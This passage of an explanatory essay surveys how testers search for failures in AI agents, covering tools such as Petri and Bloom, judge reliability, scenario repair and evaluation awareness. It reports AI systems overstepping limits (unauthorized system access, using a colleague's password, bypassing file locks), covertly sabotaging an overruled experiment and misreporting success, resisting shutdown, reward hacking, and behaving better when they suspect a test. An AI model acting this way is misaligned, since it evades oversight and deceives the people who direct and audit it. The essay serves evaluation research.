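Anthropic suggests that the attack had gained a kind of momentum. This would also explain AISI's result, since AISI made its edits when the attack was already under way. But Anthropic's early and late edits also differed in content. The early one added a concern about harm to the model's own reasoning, while the late one supplied a fact about the developers. To isolate the effect of timing, a tester would have to insert the same sentence at both points.

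Another feature worth changing is a mistake in the task itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some challenges mistakenly put the intended route off limits, and that in the most serious case the model tried permitted methods first. Replays with that mistake corrected would show whether the model attacks outsiders only when it has no permitted way to succeed.

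### Wording that suggests the answer

In a test of a language model, the edit is usually text, which, unlike a moved doormat, may suggest what the model should do. Gerson and Aditya describe a model that must report on all the files in a folder. A note in one file, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, warns that reporting certain files will lead to retraining and tells the model to leave the note out of its report. If the model leaves it out, it may want to avoid retraining, or it may just be following the note's instruction. An edit that keeps the warning but deletes the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

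The questions that testers ask can have the same problem. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered yes. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected a test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three of the seven. The first question mentions harm, which a model might not otherwise have considered while doing its task. In the replays where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. So for some models, the question itself may cause part of the gap between answers and actions.

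## Automated search for failures in language-model agents

AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack started from a past event. To find failures before they happen, a tester has to invent new scenarios, which for a language-model agent consist mostly of text. Suppose the building's managers use such an agent to answer complaints about lost parcels, and it can read emails, look up deliveries and issue refunds of up to $50. A scenario then consists of the agent's instructions, the emails and records it finds, the results its tools return, and the customers' replies.

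Random changes rarely turn one of these scenarios into a useful new one. A program that searches mazes can move one wall and get another maze, but changing a random word in an email usually gives the same email with a mistake in it. A 200-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰⁰ possible versions, nearly all of them gibberish. Testers also have no simulator that computes what an angry customer will reply, and no formula that measures whether the agent deceived someone. They therefore use other language models for these jobs. One model proposes the scenario and plays the customers and the tools, and another scores the written transcript of the rollout.

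### A language model that imitates tools

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind. Testing an agent that can transfer money would normally require a bank account or a program that imitates one. In ToolEmu, a language model instead reads the tool's description and the agent's request, then writes what the tool would plausibly return. An adversarial version also sets up circumstances in which the agent is likely to do harm. For an agent that issues refunds, it might invent two customers with the same name. Another model judges whether the agent did something dangerous.

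Ruan and colleagues built 144 test cases using 36 sets of tools. Human checkers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid in the real world, so nearly a third of the failures shown to a reviewer would have been false alarms.

### Petri: an auditor that improvises

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that gives the language model in charge of the test much more freedom. It works as follows:

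1. The tester writes a seed instruction, a description in ordinary language of what to explore. For example, it might ask whether the refund agent will exceed its limit for a persistent customer and hide this from the managers.
2. A language model called the auditor makes a plan, writes the instructions for the agent under test, known as the target, and invents tools for it.
3. The auditor sends messages as the user and makes up the result of every tool the target uses, adapting to what the target does.
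4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and continue differently. It can also write the beginning of the target's next reply.
5. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user.
6. The tester reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The fourth step makes this a branching search. The auditor reads the conversation so far and chooses what to try next, whereas a RoCUS sampler compares two numbers to determine whether to move.

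Anthropic tested the first version on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some scenarios placed the target in a fictional company, gave it a routine job such as summarizing documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing on their own initiative. More surprisingly, they sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. If the search had scored scenarios only by the damage done, there would have been no reason to show reviewers these harmless cases.

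The second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Two auditors ran each instruction, giving 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out because it often took major actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked about them. The average scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since they depend on how many seed instructions give a target the chance to misbehave.

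Anthropic also recommends trying new seed instructions on older models, which misbehave more readily, to find out whether a scenario can provoke the behavior. Uesato and colleagues used weaker versions of the humanoid for a similar reason. Both approaches have the same drawback, which is that a newer model may fail in new ways.

### Bloom: measuring one behavior

Petri is less suited to measuring how common a behavior is. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents different data and user replies in each run, so two runs from the same seed instruction may be very different tests.

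*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measurement. The tester describes one behavior and may add example transcripts. One model works out what the description means and how the behavior might arise, then writes many scenarios designed to provoke it. A model then acts out each scenario without going back to try other branches, and a judge scores the behavior from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7.

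Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors in 16 models: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favoring themselves when acting as neutral judges. They generated three sets of 100 rollouts for each model and behavior, 19,200 in total.

Nobody knows the true frequency of these behaviors, so the researchers tested Bloom on planted ones. They used hidden instructions to give a model one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as frequent in the ordinary model as in the altered one.

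Bloom writes scenarios to provoke a behavior, so the elicitation rate doesn't measure how often that behavior will occur in real use. Importance weights can seldom correct for this, because the tester usually doesn't know how likely an invented conversation is, either in the test or in real use.

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied widely. A reviewer who reads only one transcript from a middling scenario could easily misjudge what usually happens in it.

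### Training a model to find the prompt

The auditors in Petri and Bloom are general-purpose models following instructions. A tester can instead train an investigator model specifically to elicit behaviors from a target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, did this for single messages. In the simplest version, the tester names an exact reply *y*, and the investigator has to find prompts *x* that make the target produce it. Training maximizes

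E[log pₘ(y|x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, pₘ)

where pₘ is the target, p_θ is the investigator, and E is an average over the wanted replies and the investigator's prompts.

- **E[log pₘ(y|x)]** is higher when the target is more likely to give the wanted reply.
- **H(p_θ)** is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, so it rewards variety.
- **H(p_θ, pₘ)** is large when the prompts are improbable as ordinary text. Subtracting it discourages the strings of nonsense that other automated attacks often produce.

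When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator draws its prompts from a posterior:

p(x|y) ∝ pₘ(y|x) · pₘ(x)

This has the same form as the posterior that RoCUS samples. The prior here is the probability the target model assigns to the text, which may differ greatly from how often real users write it.

Li and colleagues first train the investigator on an easier task: they record the target's replies to ordinary prompts and train the investigator to reconstruct the prompt from the reply. The investigator then proposes several prompts for each wanted reply, and further training favors those that make the reply more probable. Without other constraints, the investigator tends to end up asking the target to repeat the wanted text, which works but reveals little. The researchers therefore train in rounds and penalize prompts similar to those from earlier rounds.

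When a behavior is described in words, there is no exact reply to check for, so the reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to the desired verdict on the target's reply. The investigators elicited false statements from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 85 percent of the time.

#### When the behavior almost never happens

This kind of training has the same problem with rare behaviors as a search that uses a pass-or-fail score. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies will seldom appear in a sample of 100, so the program can't distinguish a prompt that produces it at that rate from one that produces it once in a million.

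Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, developed a smoother training signal called the propensity bound. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, explains that it uses replies from a separate proposal model. A standard derivation of such a bound starts from importance weights:

log P(behavior|x) ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log pₘ(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

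Here q is the proposal model, E_q is an average over its replies, and r(y) is the judge's score for a reply, between 0 and 1. The proposal model is set up to write replies that show the behavior, and the program calculates how likely the target would have been to write them. This makes it possible to see that one prompt brings the target closer to the behavior than another, even if neither would produce it in 100 tries. The right-hand side cannot exceed the true value, so a high number is real evidence of the behavior, but a low one may only mean that the proposal model was poor.

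According to *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown's page of employer profiles, Transluce used this bound to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Transluce found, among other things, that models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The calculation requires the probabilities that the target assigns to its words, so it is easiest to apply to models with public weights.

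### How testers used these tools in 2026

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri's third version, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom, so a tester can discover a behavior and then measure it with the same software.

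Google DeepMind built its own version for coding and research agents. *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them a reason to commit sabotage and found misbehavior in about 2 to 3 percent of rollouts. It attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning the model pursued its task or played its role too zealously.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious failures and read the transcripts themselves. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a fictional AI project, and the project lead has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. In the transcript they describe, the model replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to run normally but changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had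 used the approved file.

They then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly. Open interference was the more common problem across models, which a reviewer who saw only the famous transcript would not learn.

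#### Starting from a real session

By November 2026, testers could also let the auditor take over a recorded session instead of inventing one. For Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a language model chose a suitable point to cut each of 100 real coding sessions. An auditor then continued as the user for up to three exchanges, steering toward one of three situations:

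- The user only asks questions, and the test is whether the agent changes something anyway.
- The agent's password fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file that is locked.

With three target models, this made 900 audits. Each model did worst in a different situation. Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question as an instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around the file lock, and DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used the colleague's password. Their average scores for general overeagerness, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 1.53, 1.38 and 1.50 respectively, so a reviewer given only the averages would see almost no difference. After the researchers added a written rule against bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 did not.

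#### Simulated people in distress

The same approach is useful when the scenario depends mainly on who the user is. SIM-VAIL, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, combines psychological vulnerabilities with other features of the user to make 30 profiles, and tests how chatbots respond as a conversation develops. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health, it tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations and found that they could reinforce harmful patterns of thought.

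Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with writing tasks, such as farewell notes, when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test that only asked chatbots directly about suicide could have missed this.

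### How far to trust the judge

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judges by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The next best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

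A correlation does not detect errors that shift every transcript's score by the same amount. A judge that scored each transcript two points too high would still rank them correctly, but with a threshold of 7 it would count every transcript that deserved a 5 as a failure. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most at both ends of the scale. The few large disagreements involved technical jargon or borderline behavior.

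Judges also disagree with one another. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used a panel of three models, whose agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the only judge, but it refused too often. Some judges are also inconsistent. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 often changed its score when it read the same transcript again, while Claude models almost never did. Even a consistent judge can be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

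Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real failure, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 real failures and about 200 harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. This is manageable if a person reads all 218, but estimating the failure rate from the judge's flags without that review would overstate it about elevenfold.

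Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when the result depends on whether a mathematical solution is right or a piece of code works, because its judge may not be able to tell.

### Auditors that lead the target on

The auditor writes most of what the target sees, so its choices can cause a failure or prevent one. Gram found misbehavior in 2 to 3 percent of rollouts with its usual auditor, but *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the rate rose as high as 8 percent when the auditor actively tried to provoke misbehavior in the same models.

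Slater and colleagues showed how sensitive the result can be to what an auditor could read beforehand. They asked auditors to test for reward hacking, defined here as using improper workarounds to finish impossible coding tasks, and varied only the material available to the auditors before the test. Judges scored the reward hacking from 1 to 10.

Access to a real codebase, which other researchers had used to make tests more realistic, lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairings already scored close to the minimum without it. Transcripts of the target taking a related test raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

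Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the summary of the paper describing the related test, without the transcripts. The auditors had apparently learned what kind of trap to build, rather than learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. A tester comparing two models should therefore keep the auditor and everything it reads the same, and expect the absolute scores to change with a different auditor.

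A weak auditor can make a model look safe. In one test of Bloom, a model had been altered to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points with other auditors. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that when an auditor won't act as a malicious user, or does it badly, testers underestimate the risk of catastrophic misuse. A target can also score low because it doesn't notice an opportunity for misconduct, as seemed to happen with some targets after Anthropic made Petri's opportunities less obvious. Those scores don't show what the targets would have done if they had noticed.

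Testers also steer the target by rewriting a scenario until it elicits misbehavior. Suppose a tester tries 50 versions, the model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in all of them, and the tester runs each 20 times. There is an 89 percent chance that in at least one version the model will misbehave five or more times, a rate of 25 percent or higher. Running the chosen version again removes this luck, but not the effect of tailoring a scenario to one model. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they caution that other models' low rates may only mean that nobody had found the version that would make them misbehave.

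### Many rollouts, few situations

A language model asked for 100 scenarios may write the same story 100 times with different names. Bloom lets the tester control this with a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios contains ten different situations, each with four variations. If the target passes all 50 and the results are independent, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in less than 6 percent of such scenarios. But if the variations always give the same result as the original, the tester effectively has only ten results, and the limit rises to 26 percent.

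The choice of model to write scenarios also affects which situations appear. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions about politics, Grok 4 produced more questions slanted toward the Democrats than the others, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. Using more than one model to write scenarios partly addresses this problem.

Auditing agents can also fixate on their early hypotheses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an exercise in which an agent investigates a model that has been given a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because of this fixation. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The gain resembles that from starting several chains of a sampler in different places.

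Real sessions include situations that no model would have generated, but they can also be repetitive. A random draw of 100 sessions from Lim and Neo's collection would have included about 30 from a single project, so they took sessions from each project in turn.

### Choosing what a person reads

At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need 60 hours to read Petri's 362 transcripts for one model, and about four years of full-time work to read Transluce's 50,000 conversations. Some transcripts are too long even for a model. Slater and colleagues had to drop two because they exceeded one judge's context window.

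Reviewers usually sort transcripts by the judge's score and read from the top. This finds severe failures quickly if the judge was asked to score them. Transcripts of other failures, such as a delivery robot leaving fire doors open, may end up at the bottom. Reviewers can check for these by also reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts. If 60 of them contain nothing important, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 5 percent of the rest do. This suggests that there are no common problems among them, but a set of 10,000 could still contain hundreds of unread failures.

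Other tools search for patterns across transcripts. One of these, Transluce's language-model tool Docent, helped explain why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on a set of command-line tasks. 3Blue1Brown reports that the newer model ran out of time on 49 percent of tasks, compared with 29 percent for the older one, and that the instructions never mentioned a time limit. To a reviewer reading only one failed transcript, the failure would have looked like a lack of skill.

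People and automated auditors can also divide the investigation. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three without wrongly accusing the other two. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and a model that does hide it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, could leave a transcript that neither the judge nor the reviewer has reason to open.

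## Checking that a found failure is possible, likely and the agent's fault

A failure that a search finds may be a false alarm. Human checkers rejected nearly a third of the failures that ToolEmu identified, and searches in robot simulators produce false alarms too. In a generated building, the delivery robot may fail because the desk is inside a wall, both doors are locked, 30 people are standing in one room, or the simulated people never step aside. A tester therefore has to check that the scenario is valid, the task is possible, something similar is likely enough to matter, and the real system would behave the same way.

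### Repairing an impossible layout

The simplest way to keep scenarios valid is to restrict the generator, for instance by letting it place the desk only on open floor. This is harder for rules about the whole layout, such as requiring a path from the parcels to the desk. Generators that learn from human-made examples often break such rules. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a generator on 50 levels of a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. Only 24.3 percent of the 1,000 levels it generated were playable, and 12.9 percent were both playable and unique.

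A search could use validity as its objective, but Nikolaidis points out that it would still spend many runs on invalid levels, and that testers usually want the objective to measure something else, such as how badly the agent fails. Zhang and colleagues instead repaired each invalid level with the smallest edit that would make it playable. This worked for every level and took an average of 0.13 seconds per level.

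Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, adapted the method to Overcooked, a game in which a human and a robot cook onion soup together. Their repair is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the rules are linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A kitchen has 150 tiles, and each tile *v* has eight unknowns, one for each thing that can occupy it: the human (h), the robot (r), a countertop (c), empty floor (e), a serving point (s), a dish dispenser (d), an onion dispenser (n) or a pot (p). An unknown is 1 if that thing is on the tile and 0 otherwise. The repaired kitchen must obey these rules:

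- **One thing per tile:** hᵥ + rᵥ + cᵥ + eᵥ + sᵥ + dᵥ + nᵥ + pᵥ = 1.
- **Complete equipment:** there is one human, one robot, and one or two of each kind of equipment, with at most six pieces in total.
- **Closed borders:** every tile on the edge blocks movement.
- **Everything within reach:** the program imagines water flowing from the human's tile. Some must arrive at the robot, every floor tile and every piece of equipment, but none can flow out of a tile that blocks movement. If countertops surround a pot, no water reaches it.

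Among all the kitchens that obey these rules, the program looks for the one with the lowest editing cost:

cost = 20 × (objects deleted) + 1 × (tiles that objects move)

Suppose the program can free a walled-in pot by swapping it with a countertop three tiles away. Each object moves three tiles, so the swap has a penalty of 6. Turning one of the surrounding countertops into floor deletes a countertop, which has a penalty of 20, so the swap is the better repair. If the program only counted changed tiles, it would choose the deletion, which changes one tile instead of two. Zhang and colleagues saw this difference in a Zelda level, where counting changed tiles replaced an enemy with a wall, while using their penalties swapped the enemy with a wall.

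Fontaine and colleagues run the agents only after the repair, which matters because an edit can remove a failure or create a new one. The repair program enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. When they started from random tiles, the repaired kitchens were usable but cluttered and unlike anything a person would design. A kitchen can also satisfy the rule about reach when its floor is a single narrow corridor, where the human can block the robot's way to everything beyond. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) sets up the repair in a general constraint solver so that the same setup could also generate levels.

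### Whether the agent could have succeeded

A valid scenario may still contain an impossible task. Regret is one test for this, since it is zero when no policy could have done better. AIProbe, which Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) present in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, compares the agent with an independent planner. It works as follows:

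1. The tester lists everything that can vary in the environment, with the allowed range of each setting.
2. The program samples environments, then samples tasks within each one, such as a starting point and a goal.
3. The planner looks for a safe sequence of actions that completes the task. It can use the same actions as the agent but knows nothing about the agent's policy. It estimates how far away the goal is, tries random action sequences of about that length in the simulator, and backs up when one ends in an unsafe state. If this fails, it tries a more systematic search.
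4. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved.
5. If the agent fails one of these, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner found no solution, it flags the environment or task as unsuitable.

The second step uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and draws from every interval. Suppose a tester varies the robot's starting distance from the desk and the gap between the furniture, and can run only ten scenarios. With ten intervals per setting, the scenarios include one distance and one gap from each tenth of their ranges. Ten purely random scenarios would miss, on average, about a third of the intervals for each setting (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent).

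Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 set-ups per series for each of five tasks. These are averages over ten series for three of them:

| Task | Solvable | No solution | Planner ran out of time | Agent failed a solvable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid without touching lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | about 7,700 | 268 |
| Three agents move to three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | about 13 | 98 |

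In the lava task, the agent failed in more than two thirds of the set-ups, and none of those failures was its fault. A reviewer who saw only the clips might have sent it back for retraining, which could not have helped. The comparison also revealed real flaws in agents that could not sense lava or had no penalty for touching it, which failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable set-ups.

Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write lava set-ups in which the agent would probably fail. The original agent failed in 8,793 of 10,000. It had solved every solvable set-up in AIProbe's sample, so most of GPT-4o's set-ups were probably impossible too.

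The verdict depends on how well the planner works. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about three quarters of the set-ups, so nobody knows whether those were possible. In a fourth task, a simulated two-legged walker failed about 7,880 times in 10,000, but its physics simulator does not always give the same result for the same actions. The planner could not handle this, so AIProbe could not determine whether any of the failures were the agent's fault.

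A successful planner doesn't always prove that the agent is at fault, either. The planner can try several routes in the simulator, while a robot that can't see which door is locked gets one attempt. A fairer comparison uses a system that has only the information the agent has. Extra information can still help a tester isolate the cause of a failure. Fontaine and colleagues compared their Overcooked robot, which has to guess what the human will do next, with a version that always knows. They searched for kitchens where the performance of the two versions differed most. A kitchen where the onions are far from the pot slows both versions equally, so it scores low, and the search concentrates on failures caused by wrong guesses.

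### Typical failures or the worst ones

A solvable scenario in which the agent is clearly at fault may still be too rare to matter. Zhou and colleagues argue that testing should pay at least as much attention to representative scenarios as to extreme ones. A reviewer has limited time, so each clip of a near-impossible event replaces one that would help them predict how the agent behaves on an ordinary day.

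To judge how likely a found failure is, the tester can look up its probability in the scenario distribution, but should count similar scenarios too. The exact chair positions in a clip will almost never recur, but the robot may fail whenever the gap between the chairs is under a meter. The tester can move the chairs slightly and run the robot again to see which similar layouts also cause the failure. If the failure disappears when one chair moves by a centimeter, it is probably a coincidence. If it persists across many layouts, the tester can estimate its rate with importance weights.

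Worst-case search is most justified when a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose the delivery robot knocks someone down the stairs once in 10 million deliveries. At 200 deliveries a day, one robot would do this about once in 137 years, so a sample of representative scenarios would almost never include it. But if the manufacturer sells 10,000 robots, they would knock about 73 people down the stairs each year. Nikolaidis's boiling-water accident is also unlikely, since it requires an unusual kitchen and a distracted user, but it could scald someone.

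Frequency is also not a useful guide when somebody chooses the scenario on purpose. A thief who learns that a cardboard box in the doorway sends the robot out into the street can put one there, even if one is seldom there otherwise. Likewise, anyone who finds a prompt that makes a language model leak passwords can share it, even if the prompt rarely comes up in ordinary use.

Worst-case search also doesn't rely on a scenario distribution, which may be wrong. But it needs limits on what can happen, or it will return accidents that no agent could avoid. So representative scenarios are the better default for teaching a reviewer what to expect. Testers also need the worst case when the harm could be severe or an adversary could be involved, preferably with an estimate of its frequency next to the clip.

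### Failures that exist only in the simulator

In one of Fontaine and colleagues' kitchens, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot put the last one in the pot. With no empty pot left, the simulated human walked to the full one anyway and waited there, blocking the robot. The search had found a gap in the rules for the simulated human, since a real person would probably have put the onion down.

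Fontaine and colleagues tested how much their results depended on this model by making some of the simulated human's actions random. They compared each kitchen's original and new places in the archive on one measure, the time the pair spent stuck. The rank correlation was 0.92 with no random actions, 0.76 when one action in ten was random, and 0.30 when half were. It was below 1 even without random actions because the simulator uses random moves to free stuck agents. So the results would mostly hold up under small errors in the human model, but not large ones.

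They then had 27 people play with the robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. The robot and the human moved at the same time significantly more often in the kitchens where the simulation had predicted it, and two of three measures of how unevenly they shared the work also differed as expected. But people did not get stuck significantly longer in the kitchens chosen for poor teamwork, because they quickly gave way to the robot. A reviewer who saw only the simulated runs would have expected a problem that real users solve without much thought.

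A tester can search in simulation and then repeat a few of the failures on the real system, as Dawson and colleagues did with their small car. This removes false alarms but can't reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. If every floor in the simulator is dry, no search will find that the robot slips on wet tiles.

### Language models that suspect a test

Language-model agents may notice that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This creates another difference between test and use. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized a web-search test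 and decrypted the answers.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, Anthropic's own investigations had found Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models. Anthropic acknowledged that the models' awareness of tests affects its confidence in their safety. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is not enough to measure this awareness, because models don't always mention their suspicion, as Anthropic had already acknowledged for Mythos 5.

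Anthropic therefore also has an investigator review each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behavior. Without that estimate, a reviewer can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use than in the audit.

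Comparing the transcripts in which the agent suspects a test with the rest would not show whether suspicion changes its behavior, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting ones. It is more informative to change one detail of a scenario and compare the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of the other tests of this kind, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice calls these results tentative and tried the added line in only one environment, but they suggest that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may partly reflect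 the model's ability to recognize the test.

The same doubt applies to the replays of the Mythos 5 attack. Newer Claude models behaved better in them, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

#### The effects of more realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to tell apart from real work, for example by building them from real code. Slater and colleagues gave their auditors a real codebase, which lowered the reward-hacking scores. The artificial tests may have exaggerated the problem, or the realistic ones may have offered weaker temptations. The drop doesn't show that models were less likely to suspect a test, and a tester would have to measure that separately.

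Realism can also make a test dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat reality as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the systems were real. A reviewer can fairly ask whether Claude should have noticed, but its actions are weaker evidence of what it would do if it knew its targets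 were real.

### What an empty search shows

A search that finds no failure is reassuring only if it would probably have found one if there were one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the robot has a serious flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 17 percent. If it would find the flaw only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 percent. The tester can estimate this detection rate by planting known faults, as Booth and colleagues did, but the estimate applies only to similar faults.

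The budget is easiest to interpret when the runs are random draws from the scenario distribution, because the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule doesn't work for a guided search, because most of its runs may be minor variations of one crowded room. Even a large number of runs may cover very little. By Mehta and colleagues' measure, 10,000 set-ups of the lava task covered less than one ten-thousandth of the possible combinations of settings.

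The objective limits the result too. If a search for late deliveries finds none, the robot may still leave every fire door open.

A search can find failures only in the scenarios or records it covers, and this limit is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and the scan found three incidents. It missed a fourth because Claude turned out to have had internet access in another set of transcripts, which the scan hadn't covered. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This second scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It is much better evidence than the first, partly because it covered more transcripts and found the incidents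 already known, but it could still have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access.

A tester should therefore report an empty search together with its limits. For example, the tester could write, "In 3,000 random deliveries with the southwest door open and at most five people in a room, every parcel arrived within 100 seconds." A reviewer can then see that nobody tested deliveries with the door locked, which they could not learn from "No failures found."

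## How reviewers use searched scenarios and what they learn

A failure can pass every check for realism without teaching a reviewer anything. Researchers can test whether a failure is informative by showing people the scenario and asking them to predict the agent's behavior in other situations. Few developers of search methods have run such a test. RoCUS and REACT include no user tests, and Olson and colleagues asked people to identify a flawed agent rather than predict an agent's behavior. A small experiment by Frost and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing searched scenarios with passive summaries.

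### Clips from rooms the agent seldom enters

Their method has four steps:

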